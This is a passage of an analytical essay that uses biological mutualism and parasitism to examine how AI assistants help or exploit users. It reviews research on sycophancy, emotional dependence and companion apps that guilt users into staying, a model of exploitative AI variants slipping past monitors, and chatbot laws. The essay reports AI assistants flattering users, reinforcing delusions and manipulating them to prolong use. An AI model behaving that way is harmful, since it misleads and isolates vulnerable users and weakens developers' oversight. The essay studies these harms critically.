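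The sycophantic version was no better or worse than the others for people's mood, and its social effect did not seem to be confined to people with weak social ties. When 500 other people tried all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them. The trial adds a social harm to the gap between approval and benefit that Cheng and colleagues found in single conversations. However, this result only compares two assistants, because the researchers tracked social satisfaction throughout the three weeks and the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys.

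### Heavy use as cause or symptom

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers controlled for how lonely each person was at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the result. But they did not assign people to different amounts of use, so something else, such as a breakup during the trial, could have increased both loneliness and use.

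The same team's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), divided these participants into ten groups by total use. Socialising fell and dependence rose most clearly in the groups that used ChatGPT most. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, which makes it harder to say how common these changes would be among ordinary users.

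Participants in that trial also used the chatbot fairly lightly, including those classed as heavy users. The average was just over five minutes a day and the highest was about 28. Many of the heaviest users would barely have qualified for the deactivation trial, which required at least 15 minutes a day. The results are therefore a poor guide to the effects of talking to a chatbot for three hours every night.

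The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues is a better test of cause and effect. If time spent with AI causes loneliness, the people who use it most should benefit most from giving it up. But people's usual daily use made practically no difference to how much their loneliness fell. This is some evidence that heavy use is a symptom of loneliness rather than a cause, although participants estimated their own use and the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference.

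People with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they stopped using it than people with newer accounts did. Perhaps people gradually turn to an assistant for more of the small requests they once made of each other, in which case years of moderate use would matter more than hours per day. But people who signed up early may also differ in other ways from those who came later, and a trial can't randomly assign how long people have already been using ChatGPT.

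Longer studies lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers tried to correct for dropout. However, people whose friendships are fading may well turn to a companion app, which would produce the same pattern.

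A trial could test whether heavy use causes harm or is a symptom of it by randomly assigning people to 15 minutes a day, an hour a day, or no access. None of these trials did that. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the assistant was rather than how long people used it. Until someone runs such a trial, there is no good basis for saying how many minutes a day are too many.

### Harm to a small share of users

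Even a well-run trial can miss a serious harm if it is rare. Suppose an assistant severely harms one user in a thousand. A group of 500 would have about a 61% chance of including no one who was harmed, and a single case would barely change the group's average. Usage data covers far more people, but it rarely shows how they are doing once they close the app.

Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to detect emotional content, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. They focused on the heaviest users of voice mode. Among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely had emotional conversations. Such conversations were common among the tenth of users with the most emotional content, and they made up more than half of all conversations for a few people. Over time, emotional content stayed level or declined for most users but increased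 for a small group.

Emotional conversations are not necessarily harmful, and many users presumably found them comforting. The team also surveyed 4,076 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations, but they were a minority. Respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so they may not be typical.

*Who's in Charge?* looked for something closer to harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live by their values.

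A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential to distort actions if the user was handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

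Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, ratings that close could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

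The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Many of these users had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always tell the chatbot.

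About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The potential was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or unable to manage without it. This may mean the same assistant is riskier for people in difficulty, but they also bring it harder questions.

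These rates count conversations, not people. If 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, a rate of 0.076% means 76 severe cases. These could be spread across 76 people, which would suggest a small risk to many users, or they could all involve one person, who would be badly harmed. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell which was closer to the truth.

The team tracked changes in the rates using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude,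 or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

Users tended to give these conversations a thumbs-up, but when the researchers tested a standard reward model on 360 difficult prompts, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering responses. A company can therefore collect ratings that favour such responses without fully training that preference into its assistant.

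The study shows that the potential for harm is uneven enough to make an average a poor guide to the risk for the most vulnerable people. It cannot show whether users were better or worse off overall. Someone who got bad relationship advice from Claude might also have got useful help with a tax form, and a friend might have given the same bad advice.

### What would show a change of sign

None of these trials shows the same assistant leaving people better off than no assistant in one setting and worse off in another. Two separate trials with opposite results would not be enough to show this either. In a hypothetical example, one trial finds that an AI tutor raises schoolchildren's mathematics scores by 0.25 SD, and another finds that access to a tutor lowers university grades by 0.35 SD.

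Context dependence in Hoeksema and Bruna's sense requires the same two partners, so this apparent match with the continuum's prediction may not be evidence for it. If the trials used different tutors, the university students might have had a worse one.

The amount of use could differ too. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.25 SD but only one student in ten uses it, the average gain across the school is 0.025 SD. A small average effect may therefore mean that the tutor doesn't help much or that few students used it.

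The outcomes would not be equivalent either. A mathematics test measures what students can do on the day, while a university grade may combine exams with coursework and depends on how instructors mark. The two groups of students might also have had different help without the tutor. Even a mediocre tutor could be a large improvement where a teacher has little time for each child, but it could add nothing, or get in the way, where students already have good teaching and time to practise.

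Supervision is one condition worth testing, since a more structured tutor largely prevented the harm in Bastani and colleagues' school experiment. But that structure was part of the tutor's design, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher's guidance would have the same effect. A direct test would compare three groups of similar students on the same course. The first would use a tutor under a teacher's guidance, the second would use the same tutor however they liked, and the third would not use it. If the first group did better than the third and the second did worse than the third, supervision would have changed the tutor's effect from harmful to beneficial.

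## What keeps partners cooperative, and whether users have it

Biologists explain the stability of mutualisms mainly by partner choice (leaving or avoiding a partner that gives poor returns), sanctions (imposing a loss on such a partner) and shared interests, which leave a partner little to gain from doing harm. If users of AI assistants had equally strong protections, a provider that exploited them would usually lose by doing so.

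### Clients that swim away

Cleaner wrasse would rather eat their clients' mucus than the parasites on them. When a cleaner bites a client to get mucus, a visitor that can reach several cleaning stations usually leaves and goes to another cleaner next time, while a resident with only one station nearby chases the cleaner. Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether either response makes cleaners eat their less preferred food.

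Researchers gave 24 wild-caught cleaner fish plastic plates in place of client fish. Each plate carried prawn and a mixture containing fish flakes, which the cleaners liked less. Eating prawn made the plate "flee" from the tank for eight of the cleaners and chase another eight for a second or two. For the remaining eight, the plate did not react. Before training, about 91% of the first seven items the cleaners ate were prawn. After six training sessions, the cleaners whose plates had fled or chased them ate significantly less prawn, even when the plate no longer reacted. The others ate more prawn than before.

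A client that leaves therefore protects itself and also teaches the cleaner to behave better. Bshary and Grutter suggest that cleaners learn this quickly because they have more than 2,000 interactions a day in the wild. Providers get feedback on an even larger scale as users come and go. But someone who stops using an assistant may be responding to something that happened months ago, or to the price, whereas a client jolts the moment a cleaner bites it, so its departure follows directly from the harm.

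Clients also put up with more cheating when they need cleaning more. In Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, a client's net benefit from staying a moment longer is:

$$w(k,t)=\max(k-t,\,0)-x(t)$$

Here $k$ is how much the client needs cleaning at the start, $t$ is how long the visit has lasted and $x(t)$ is how much the cleaner is cheating. The client leaves when $w$ reaches zero. A client with a need of 0.5 tolerates cheating of up to 0.4 at time 0.1, but only 0.1 at time 0.4, when fewer parasites are left. A client with a need of 0.8 still tolerates 0.4 at time 0.4.

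The model predicts that cleaners will cheat less as a visit goes on, because clients become more willing to leave. Pessina and colleagues confirmed this on reefs and in the laboratory for two species of cleaner. One of these species roams so widely that a client may struggle to avoid the same individual later. The threat of ending the current visit therefore seems to be enough to limit cheating, even without the threat of avoiding the cleaner in future.

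By the same logic, the people who benefit most from an assistant will tolerate the most exploitation. A lonely person with nobody else to talk to may tolerate a companion app that begs them to stay, while a casual user would delete it. A client's need also shrinks as the cleaner works, but a user's loneliness may not shrink during a conversation, so a provider that keeps exploiting lonely users may not lose them.

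### What users reward when they choose

Someone who only asks an assistant occasional questions can switch to a rival in minutes, but this protects them only if they prefer assistants that do them good. A client fish that leaves a cleaner after being bitten rewards cleaners that eat parasites, whereas a user who leaves an honest assistant for a flattering one rewards flattery. Suppose a flattering assistant loses 10% of its users to an honest rival each month, and the rival loses 15% of its users in return. The flattering assistant will eventually have 60% of their combined users, even though everyone is free to leave. More competition would not necessarily help, because a third company would have the same reason to flatter.

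Users may also struggle to tell which assistant is better before they have used it for some time. Legumes have the same difficulty with their rhizobia. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* reports that pea plants could not distinguish a nitrogen-supplying strain from an otherwise identical one that supplied none until they had formed root nodules to house the bacteria. By the time a user can judge an assistant and decides to leave, it may have stored a year of their conversations.

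Exploitative partners may also adapt faster than their hosts. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, rhizobia can divide within hours, while their host takes months or years to reproduce, so cheats are much more likely to appear among the bacteria. The team behind the mental-health chatbot Ash could test a new prompt in 48 hours, but a user would probably need much longer to notice that the new prompt had kept them up late.

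Users' freedom to choose or quit an app still gives them some protection. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people were much more inclined to quit an app that begged them to stay or role-played grabbing them. Users can also choose well when they soon see the result, such as when code fails to run or a bad translation embarrasses them in front of a client.

### Plants that cut off their bacteria

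Legumes cannot reliably keep out bacteria that provide little nitrogen, so they punish them afterwards. Experimenters demonstrated this in soybeans by replacing the air around some roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria there almost no nitrogen to pass on. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. Within 48 hours, oxygen levels inside the affected nodules had fallen, probably because the plant had restricted the supply. The plants responded the same way when the experimenters treated only a single nodule, so they can punish one nodule while still supporting the one beside it.

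Whether a plant punishes a mediocre partner can depend on the alternatives. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave peas pairs of rhizobial strains that were genetically identical except in how much nitrogen they supplied. One strain supplied about 30% as much as the best. The plants supported it when its competitor supplied nothing, but sanctioned it when its competitor was the best strain. The sanctioned strain's nodules contained far fewer of the specialised cells that supply nitrogen, and the bacteria that could still reproduce were smaller.

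Users may likewise accept an assistant that flatters them a little as long as every rival does too. One assistant that is pleasant, capable and honest could therefore raise what people expect of the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests suggest such an assistant already exists, but most users have no easy way to find it, since they rarely put the same question to several assistants.

Peas also can't punish just one strain in a nodule that contains two. Underwood and colleagues found that the plants treated both strains equally but sanctioned the mixed nodule as a whole, so a useless strain gained little by sharing a nodule with a good one. Users who cancel an assistant likewise reject all of it. A programmer who dislikes how an assistant prolongs conversations can leave only by giving up its help with code. If that help is good enough, the programmer stays, and the assistant isn't punished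 for prolonging conversations.

Punishing a partner also takes resources. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes a model in which well-supplied individuals double their investment in policing and poorly supplied ones invest nothing. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports a trade-off in legumes between sanctioning bacteria and defending against attackers. People going through a divorce or an illness may similarly have little to spare for checking an assistant's advice or pursuing a complaint.

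Developers, as well as users, can impose sanctions on an assistant. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But it relied on people noticing the problem, and the update's flattery was unusually blatant.

### Partners that rise and fall together

In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used bacteria that live inside amoebae to test the theory that microbes are less harmful when they spread through their host's offspring. In some cultures, they removed free bacteria every day and added no new hosts, so the bacteria passed almost entirely from dividing amoebae to their daughter cells. In others, they discarded the infected amoebae each week, so the bacteria had to infect new ones.

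After 14 months, or more than 500 bacterial generations, the researchers put both kinds of bacteria into fresh amoebae. The bacteria that had needed new hosts roughly halved the amoebae's growth rate, while the inherited ones had no measurable effect. This result fits the theory better than the M13 virus experiments did. Much of the change seems to have come from variants that were already present. Of 1,436 genetic variants in the starting population, about 81% became more common in the bacteria that needed new hosts than in the inherited ones. A provider could likewise make an assistant more exploitative just by repeatedly choosing whichever version attracts the most new customers.

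Inheritance made the bacteria harmless rather than helpful, and in other partnerships it does not prevent exploitation. *The role of exploitation* describes green algae that live inside the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* and pass to its offspring. The algae give their host an estimated 57% of the carbon they capture, yet they grow faster outside it at every light level. The host controls how many algae it carries and keeps them short of nitrogen. It needs algae to succeed, but it does not need them to do as well as they could alone. Similarly, a provider needs its users to keep coming back, which they may do without being better off.

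Partners are more strongly tied when helping the other also benefits the helper, as it did for the plants and fungi in the model by Grasso and colleagues. Similarly, a small business that uses an assistant well can grow and buy more subscriptions. A companion app may instead lose business by helping a user make friends, since that user then needs the app less.

Payment by result could strengthen this tie, because it would follow the user's benefit more closely than a flat subscription does. For instance, the provider of an assistant that helps tenants recover their deposits could keep a tenth of what is recovered. It would earn nothing by prolonging the conversation, but it would have reason to neglect tenants with small or difficult claims. In the earlier example of weekly hours, a provider paid a tenth of the user's net effect would earn most at 3.2 hours, which is also best for the user.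 Providers can't bill for net effect, but a health service could pay for an app according to how much more its patients' symptoms improved than those of similar patients without it.

Providers could also change how they choose between versions without changing what they charge. Companies such as Meta already assign versions to users at random and compare engagement. They could ask a sample of the same users three months later how they were sleeping or whether the advice had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,300 answers for each version, a small number for a product with millions of users. The comparison would be slow and would not show whether either version was better than no assistant, but it would stop a provider from mistaking an increase in use for an increase in benefit.

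### How strong a sanction has to be

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, offers a way to calculate when such checks are sufficient. He models humanity and a population of AI systems that may become far more capable than people, to determine whether humans would remain better off than before AI. Mohseni does not extend the model to a single user in humanity's place and a provider in the AI's.

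He begins with bargaining, which guarantees each party only its outside option. A dependent user's outside option can be worse than the baseline. In the model, a partner with overwhelming bargaining power gives the weaker side only the greater of its outside option and what it needs to stay productive.

Individual users are also easy to replace. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get the same contribution from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its outside option, however much the AI needs the contribution. A company with a billion users loses little when one leaves. Users have more leverage when they act together, as when their protests brought back GPT-4o.

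Competition favours users in Mohseni's model, where rival AIs bid against each other to work with humans until the winner is no better off than the losers. But this assumes that people accept the offer that is actually best for them, which is doubtful for assistants because users prefer flattery.

The part of the model most relevant to sanctions compares cooperative and exploitative variants of an AI. A cooperative variant leaves a share $x_a$ of its resources to humans and keeps $1-x_a$. An exploitative variant leaves nothing, but monitors detect it with probability $q$ and then remove a fraction $\sigma$ of what it has. On average, it keeps $1-\sigma q$. Variants spread in proportion to what they keep, so the exploitative one spreads when:

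$$\sigma q<x_a$$

Suppose the cooperative variant gives up a share of 0.2 and monitors remove half of what an exploitative variant has when they catch it:

| Chance of detection | Cooperative variant keeps | Exploitative variant keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Exploitative variant spreads |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither has an advantage |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Exploitative variant dies out |

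For example, an assistant might earn $100 million a year by exploiting its users and $80 million otherwise. If a regulator took half of the $100 million but caught only three offenders in ten, the expected penalty would be $15 million. That is less than the $20 million gained, so exploitation would still pay. If the regulator took less than a fifth of the $100 million, exploitation would pay even if every offender were caught.

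Unlike bacteria, a provider can choose not to exploit its users even when exploiting them would be profitable. Mohseni counts a developer retiring a harmful variant as a sanction. The condition is therefore better read as a measure of the provider's incentive to exploit users than as a prediction that it will. A company that resists this incentive may still fall behind competitors that exploit their users.

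Detection may also become harder as exploitation spreads. If the monitors come from the same population as the variants they check, some of them will be exploitative themselves. Mohseni assumes that the chance of detection falls in proportion, from $q_0$ when there are no exploitative variants to $q_0(1-z)$ when their share is $z$. The tipping point is:

$$z^{\dagger}=1-\frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}$$

With the same numbers and $q_0$ at 0.5, exploitative variants die out if their share is below 0.2 and take over if it is above. This matters for assistants because developers often use one AI model to judge another. A judge model biased towards flattery will not reliably penalise it, so Mohseni's recommendation to draw monitors from outside the population seems sensible here too.

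Good intentions can also weaken when a provider measures the wrong thing. Mohseni considers an AI that gives weight $\alpha$ to a proxy for human welfare, where a fraction $\psi$ of the proxy reflects actual welfare and the rest is constant. It behaves as if it gave actual welfare a weight of only:

$$\frac{\alpha\psi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\psi}$$

If both $\alpha$ and $\psi$ are 0.5, the effective weight is one-third. User ratings could be worse, because the misleading part of a rating is not constant. A flattering answer can raise the rating while harming the user.

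### What tests can detect

Researchers can already test assistants for several of these behaviours before anyone is harmed. De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested for inappropriate agreement, and Kirk and colleagues scored models for relationship-seeking. These tests work well for common behaviour. Even at Chai's rate of 13.5%, the lowest among the five manipulative companion apps, a test of ten goodbyes would have about a 77% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

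Behaviour that depends on who is asking is much harder to find. If an assistant treats 2% of people badly, a test with ten randomly chosen simulated users has only about an 18% chance of including anyone from that group. Testers can improve the odds by writing profiles of vulnerable people, but they have to guess which weaknesses matter. They also can't simulate slow harms, because a scripted user does not lose a skill or drift away from friends. Month-long trials with real people are the best available test for dependence, but few providers would delay every update by a month to run them.

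A test also needs consequences. Ash rejected any prompt that tested poorly for safety or sycophancy, but when academics publish a poor score, the provider decides whether to act on it. The large differences between models suggest that some developers work harder than others to reduce sycophancy, but they don't suggest that public testing is the reason.

### Laws for companion chatbots

New York and California were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's SB 243 was the first such law with protections designed for minors, which New York's S-3008C lacked. Under SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and operators must have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Users known to be minors must also get a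 reminder every three hours to take a break.

An earlier version of the bill included a duty to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Later amendments narrowed the bill's requirements, exempted some products and dropped outside audits, according to the California Legislature. The law's main duties now concern disclosure and crises, so a chatbot could meet them and still keep an adult talking for hours.

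SB 243 does allow users to impose sanctions, because anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue (Gunderson Dettmer, *California SB 243*). That could be a strong deterrent where the injury is obvious. But someone who has gradually lost touch with friends would find it much harder to prove what caused the loss, or that the company had broken a rule.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone children's protections. If they allow children, they must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and undergo independent audits. They must also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations by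 default. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and companies that fail to act could be liable.

These rules come closer to the biological checks. An assessment before release could detect a harmful version before it spreads, and an assistant without a long memory is easier to leave. Besides companion apps, the law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general assistants. But an operator that keeps children out avoids most of the duties. The audit reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so parents can't use them to choose a safer product.

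It is too early to know whether either law works, because most of the duties in Adam's Law and SB 243's annual reports don't begin until July 2027. Limits on assistants could also cut people off from something useful. California's governor signed a law against addictive social media features for under-16s on the same day as Adam's Law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that its definition was so broad that it would amount to a ban and deprive young people of "essential information and experiences". A badly drawn limit on assistants could similarly deprive a teenager of help with homework, which may be why Adam's Law restricts features and time instead of banning the product.

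Providers also help write the rules. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products. Companies know their products well, so their advice can improve a law, but it can also lower the chance of detection for the products that earn them most. They have many opportunities to advise, as state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

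### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

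An attorney general can act for many people at once, including those who never realised that an assistant had harmed them, so such suits partly make up for the weakness of individual users. But a soybean plant responds within two days, while a court may take years, during which the provider may replace the model several times. The suits also focus on severe harm and misleading claims about safety. Even if the states win, a provider might handle crises better and warn people more clearly but still choose model versions by daily use.

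Character.AI, a companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Legal trouble may have contributed to its failure, but harmless companies also go bankrupt, so the case is weak evidence that sanctions work.

According to the company's announcement, a buyer won Character.AI at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This differs from a soybean's punishment of bacteria, which leaves them with fewer descendants, because Character.AI's owners can lose most of their investment while the product continues under a new owner. Whether it becomes safer will depend on what the new owner changes.

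## Where the biological analogy fails

The sale of Character.AI has no counterpart in biology, because nobody can buy a strain of bacteria together with the soybeans it lives in. A difference like this matters to the analogy when it changes a prediction, such as how suddenly harm will appear, whether it will last or who will suffer it. Many differences don't matter in this way. An assistant has no cells, for instance, but this doesn't affect whether its users are better or worse off.

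### Breeders with foresight

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution will shape AI whatever its developers intend. He expects selfish systems to spread because AI systems differ, companies copy the ones that do well, and competition discourages restraint. Hendrycks worries mainly about future AI agents that might take control from humanity, but similar reasoning could apply to assistants that compete for users.

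In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in fitness and inheritance. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Companies decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI as domesticated.

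They also point out that domesticated does not mean safe, because people have bred some dogs to fight. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does, and object that even if developers select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people would still be breeding AI for profit, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. Both sides accept that tuning for engagement could harm people, but they disagree about whether to call it blind evolution.

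A company chooses between versions of its assistant deliberately, as a breeder chooses between animals, so it can do things that natural selection can't. It can reject a version that would be popular now because tests suggest that people will regret using it. It can also make a large change in one release or bring back an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Harm to users from assistants should therefore start and stop more abruptly than harm from evolving microbes.

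A company can foresee only the harms it looks for. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders follow a plan, from unconscious selection, in which they favour certain animals without one. A company that keeps whichever version has the best retention is unconsciously selecting for everything that raises retention, which may include flattery and guilt-inducing goodbyes. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models to win over an audience made them misaligned as a side effect.

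In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that people have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures are hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true but notes that dog breeders also relied on outward behaviour for millennia. However, an assistant that leaves people slightly more isolated each month is harder to notice than a dog that bites.

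An assistant that has learned one user's jokes, worries and family history leaves no offspring, whereas bacteria inside an amoeba can have descendants in its daughter cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* focuses on transitions that create a new, higher-level unit of selection. A user and an assistant are not such a unit, because a pair that gets on well doesn't produce more pairs like it. The theory that inherited microbes become less harmful to their hosts therefore gives no reason to expect an assistant to become less harmful over a long relationship. Any improvement has to come from the next version, which the company chooses by how it performs across all its users.

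### Douglas's four differences

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas lists four ways AI personas differ from biological parasites, and all four apply at least partly to commercial assistants. He notes that text patterns can recombine freely, which may speed up adaptation but makes separate strains less stable. Companies can likewise copy features from one another, so the five companion apps that resist goodbyes may not have developed this behaviour independently. Their similarity is therefore only weak evidence that engagement pressure reliably produces it.

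Parasites also can't plan, whereas language models can do something like reasoning about what to try next. The team behind Ash used AI agents to read conversations and propose new prompts, so the variation was not random. Such a process should reach its target in fewer attempts than natural selection would, whether or not the target is good for users. Douglas hopes that smarter models will be less willing to take part in harmful patterns, but he suspects that the patterns will adapt faster than this happens.

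Parasites evolve alongside their hosts over long periods, but companies replace models within months. Douglas expects this rapid replacement to favour patterns that work on many models, or to eliminate many patterns. Replacing a model makes less difference to a provider, because the user's account, habits and stored memories can survive the change.

People control the environment, and this difference from biology limits prediction the most. Douglas suggests changing how much models remember and how readily they adopt user-defined personas, in the hope that beneficial personas will outlast the others. A forecast does not change how a fungus behaves, but a company may make such changes in response to a warning, so even a well-founded warning can fail to come true.

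### Choices, feelings and second thoughts

In biology, reproductive success both measures how well an organism is doing and determines which variants become more common. Mohseni's model of humans and AI separates the two, using payoffs to measure how well each side is doing and fitness only for the spread of AI variants. This separation changes the prediction about how defences arise. Plants harmed by a fungus leave fewer seeds, so resistant plants become more common. People harmed by an assistant do not disappear from the population in this way, so resistance has to come from learning or from rules. Learning can be much faster than evolution, but only if people notice the harm.

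A person's good could mean getting what they choose, feeling well or approving of their life on reflection, and an assistant can help by one of these standards while harming by another. Someone who looks after a father with dementia might talk to an assistant every evening instead of phoning their sister. They renew the subscription each month and feel calmer than they would have without it, so the net effect is positive by their choices and their feelings. Two years later, they have grown apart from their sister and wish they had never started using the assistant, which makes the net effect negative by the standard of reflective approval.

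The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a milder, real example. Participants wanted payment to give up AI but became slightly less lonely without it, so AI appears beneficial if judged by their choices but harmful if judged by their loneliness.

Each measure of benefit has a weakness. If choice defines benefit, then anyone who freely keeps using an assistant benefits from it, and researchers will almost never find parasitism. If they rely on feelings, they can miss losses that take years to hurt. Reflective approval depends on when researchers ask and what the person knows by then. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to a flattering assistant described it as objective about as often as people who had talked to a less flattering one, so reflection alone may not reveal the flattery.

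A single reply can help a user by one measure and harm them by another. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for wellbeing, describes conversations in which frightened users grew more detached from reality while the assistant kept supporting their interpretation of events. Reassurance may have calmed them, but the assistant combined it with agreement.

Some researchers judge the relationship by the flow of information instead. *Parasitic Masquerade* (2026) simulates societies of people and machines and finds that parasitism can look like healthy learning. Users work hard and learn a lot, but they learn through the machine rather than from the world. As in the earlier model by Hu-Bolz and Stovold, the direction of the flow does not establish harm.

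### One company and millions of users

A parasite that takes too much may kill its host before it can spread, so natural selection can favour restraint. A company with ten million users loses little when any one of them leaves. Suppose each user brings in $10 a year, and a new version raises income by 1% but harms 1,000 people so badly that they leave. The company gains about $1 million a year and loses $10,000.

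Natural selection works on averages, as engagement optimisation does. A microbe that kills one host in 10,000 but spreads 1% faster from all the others will usually become more common. The analogy misleads mainly when it suggests that a company depends on each user as an inherited bacterium depends on its only host, and will therefore avoid harming any user.

Some of the patterns Douglas describes are under even less pressure to limit the harm they do to people. If a persona persuades someone to publish text that later enters a model's training data, the pattern's further spread no longer depends on that person's wellbeing. If AI systems pass the pattern directly to one another, harm to humans may not slow its spread at all.

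Companies also face penalties that parasites don't, since a harmed user can sue or talk to a journalist. In the example, paying $990 to each of the 1,000 people would cancel the company's gain. Boudry and Friederich describe how the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They argue that competition has made flying safer because passengers care about safety and accidents damage an airline's reputation. Such pressure should work best on an assistant's most visible harms.

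A provider can also change every relationship on the same day, whereas a mutation has to spread from host to host. Harm may therefore reach every user before researchers can study it, leaving them no unaffected users for comparison unless the provider keeps some on the old version. A repair can spread just as quickly. Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a user reading one exchange at a time can hardly detect a drift over months, while the provider could see it in data from many users.

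### Consent, deception and duty

Consent can distinguish two relationships between a person and a company even when the harms and benefits are the same. It plays no part in how biologists classify a plant's relationship with its fungus. One man knows that he is losing sleep and friendships because of a companion app but keeps it anyway. Another loses just as much, and the company earns the same from him, but it has deceived him through the app, which convinced him that it would suffer if he left.

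A company can also wrong someone without harming them. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user that a friend is worried about them, and the user sees a doctor, who finds a treatable cancer. The user has benefited enormously from being lied to. Fairness raises a similar problem. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) holds that a mutualism can become exploitative when one side takes a disproportionate share of the benefits. A relationship in which the provider gains 100 units and the user gains one might qualify, but a biologist would still call it a mutualism. Mohseni, who uses the biological baseline, acknowledges that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently.

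These moral differences change predictions because people, unlike plants, react to them. Someone who discovers a lie may abandon an assistant that was helping them, and a court may punish a broken promise without measuring anyone's wellbeing.

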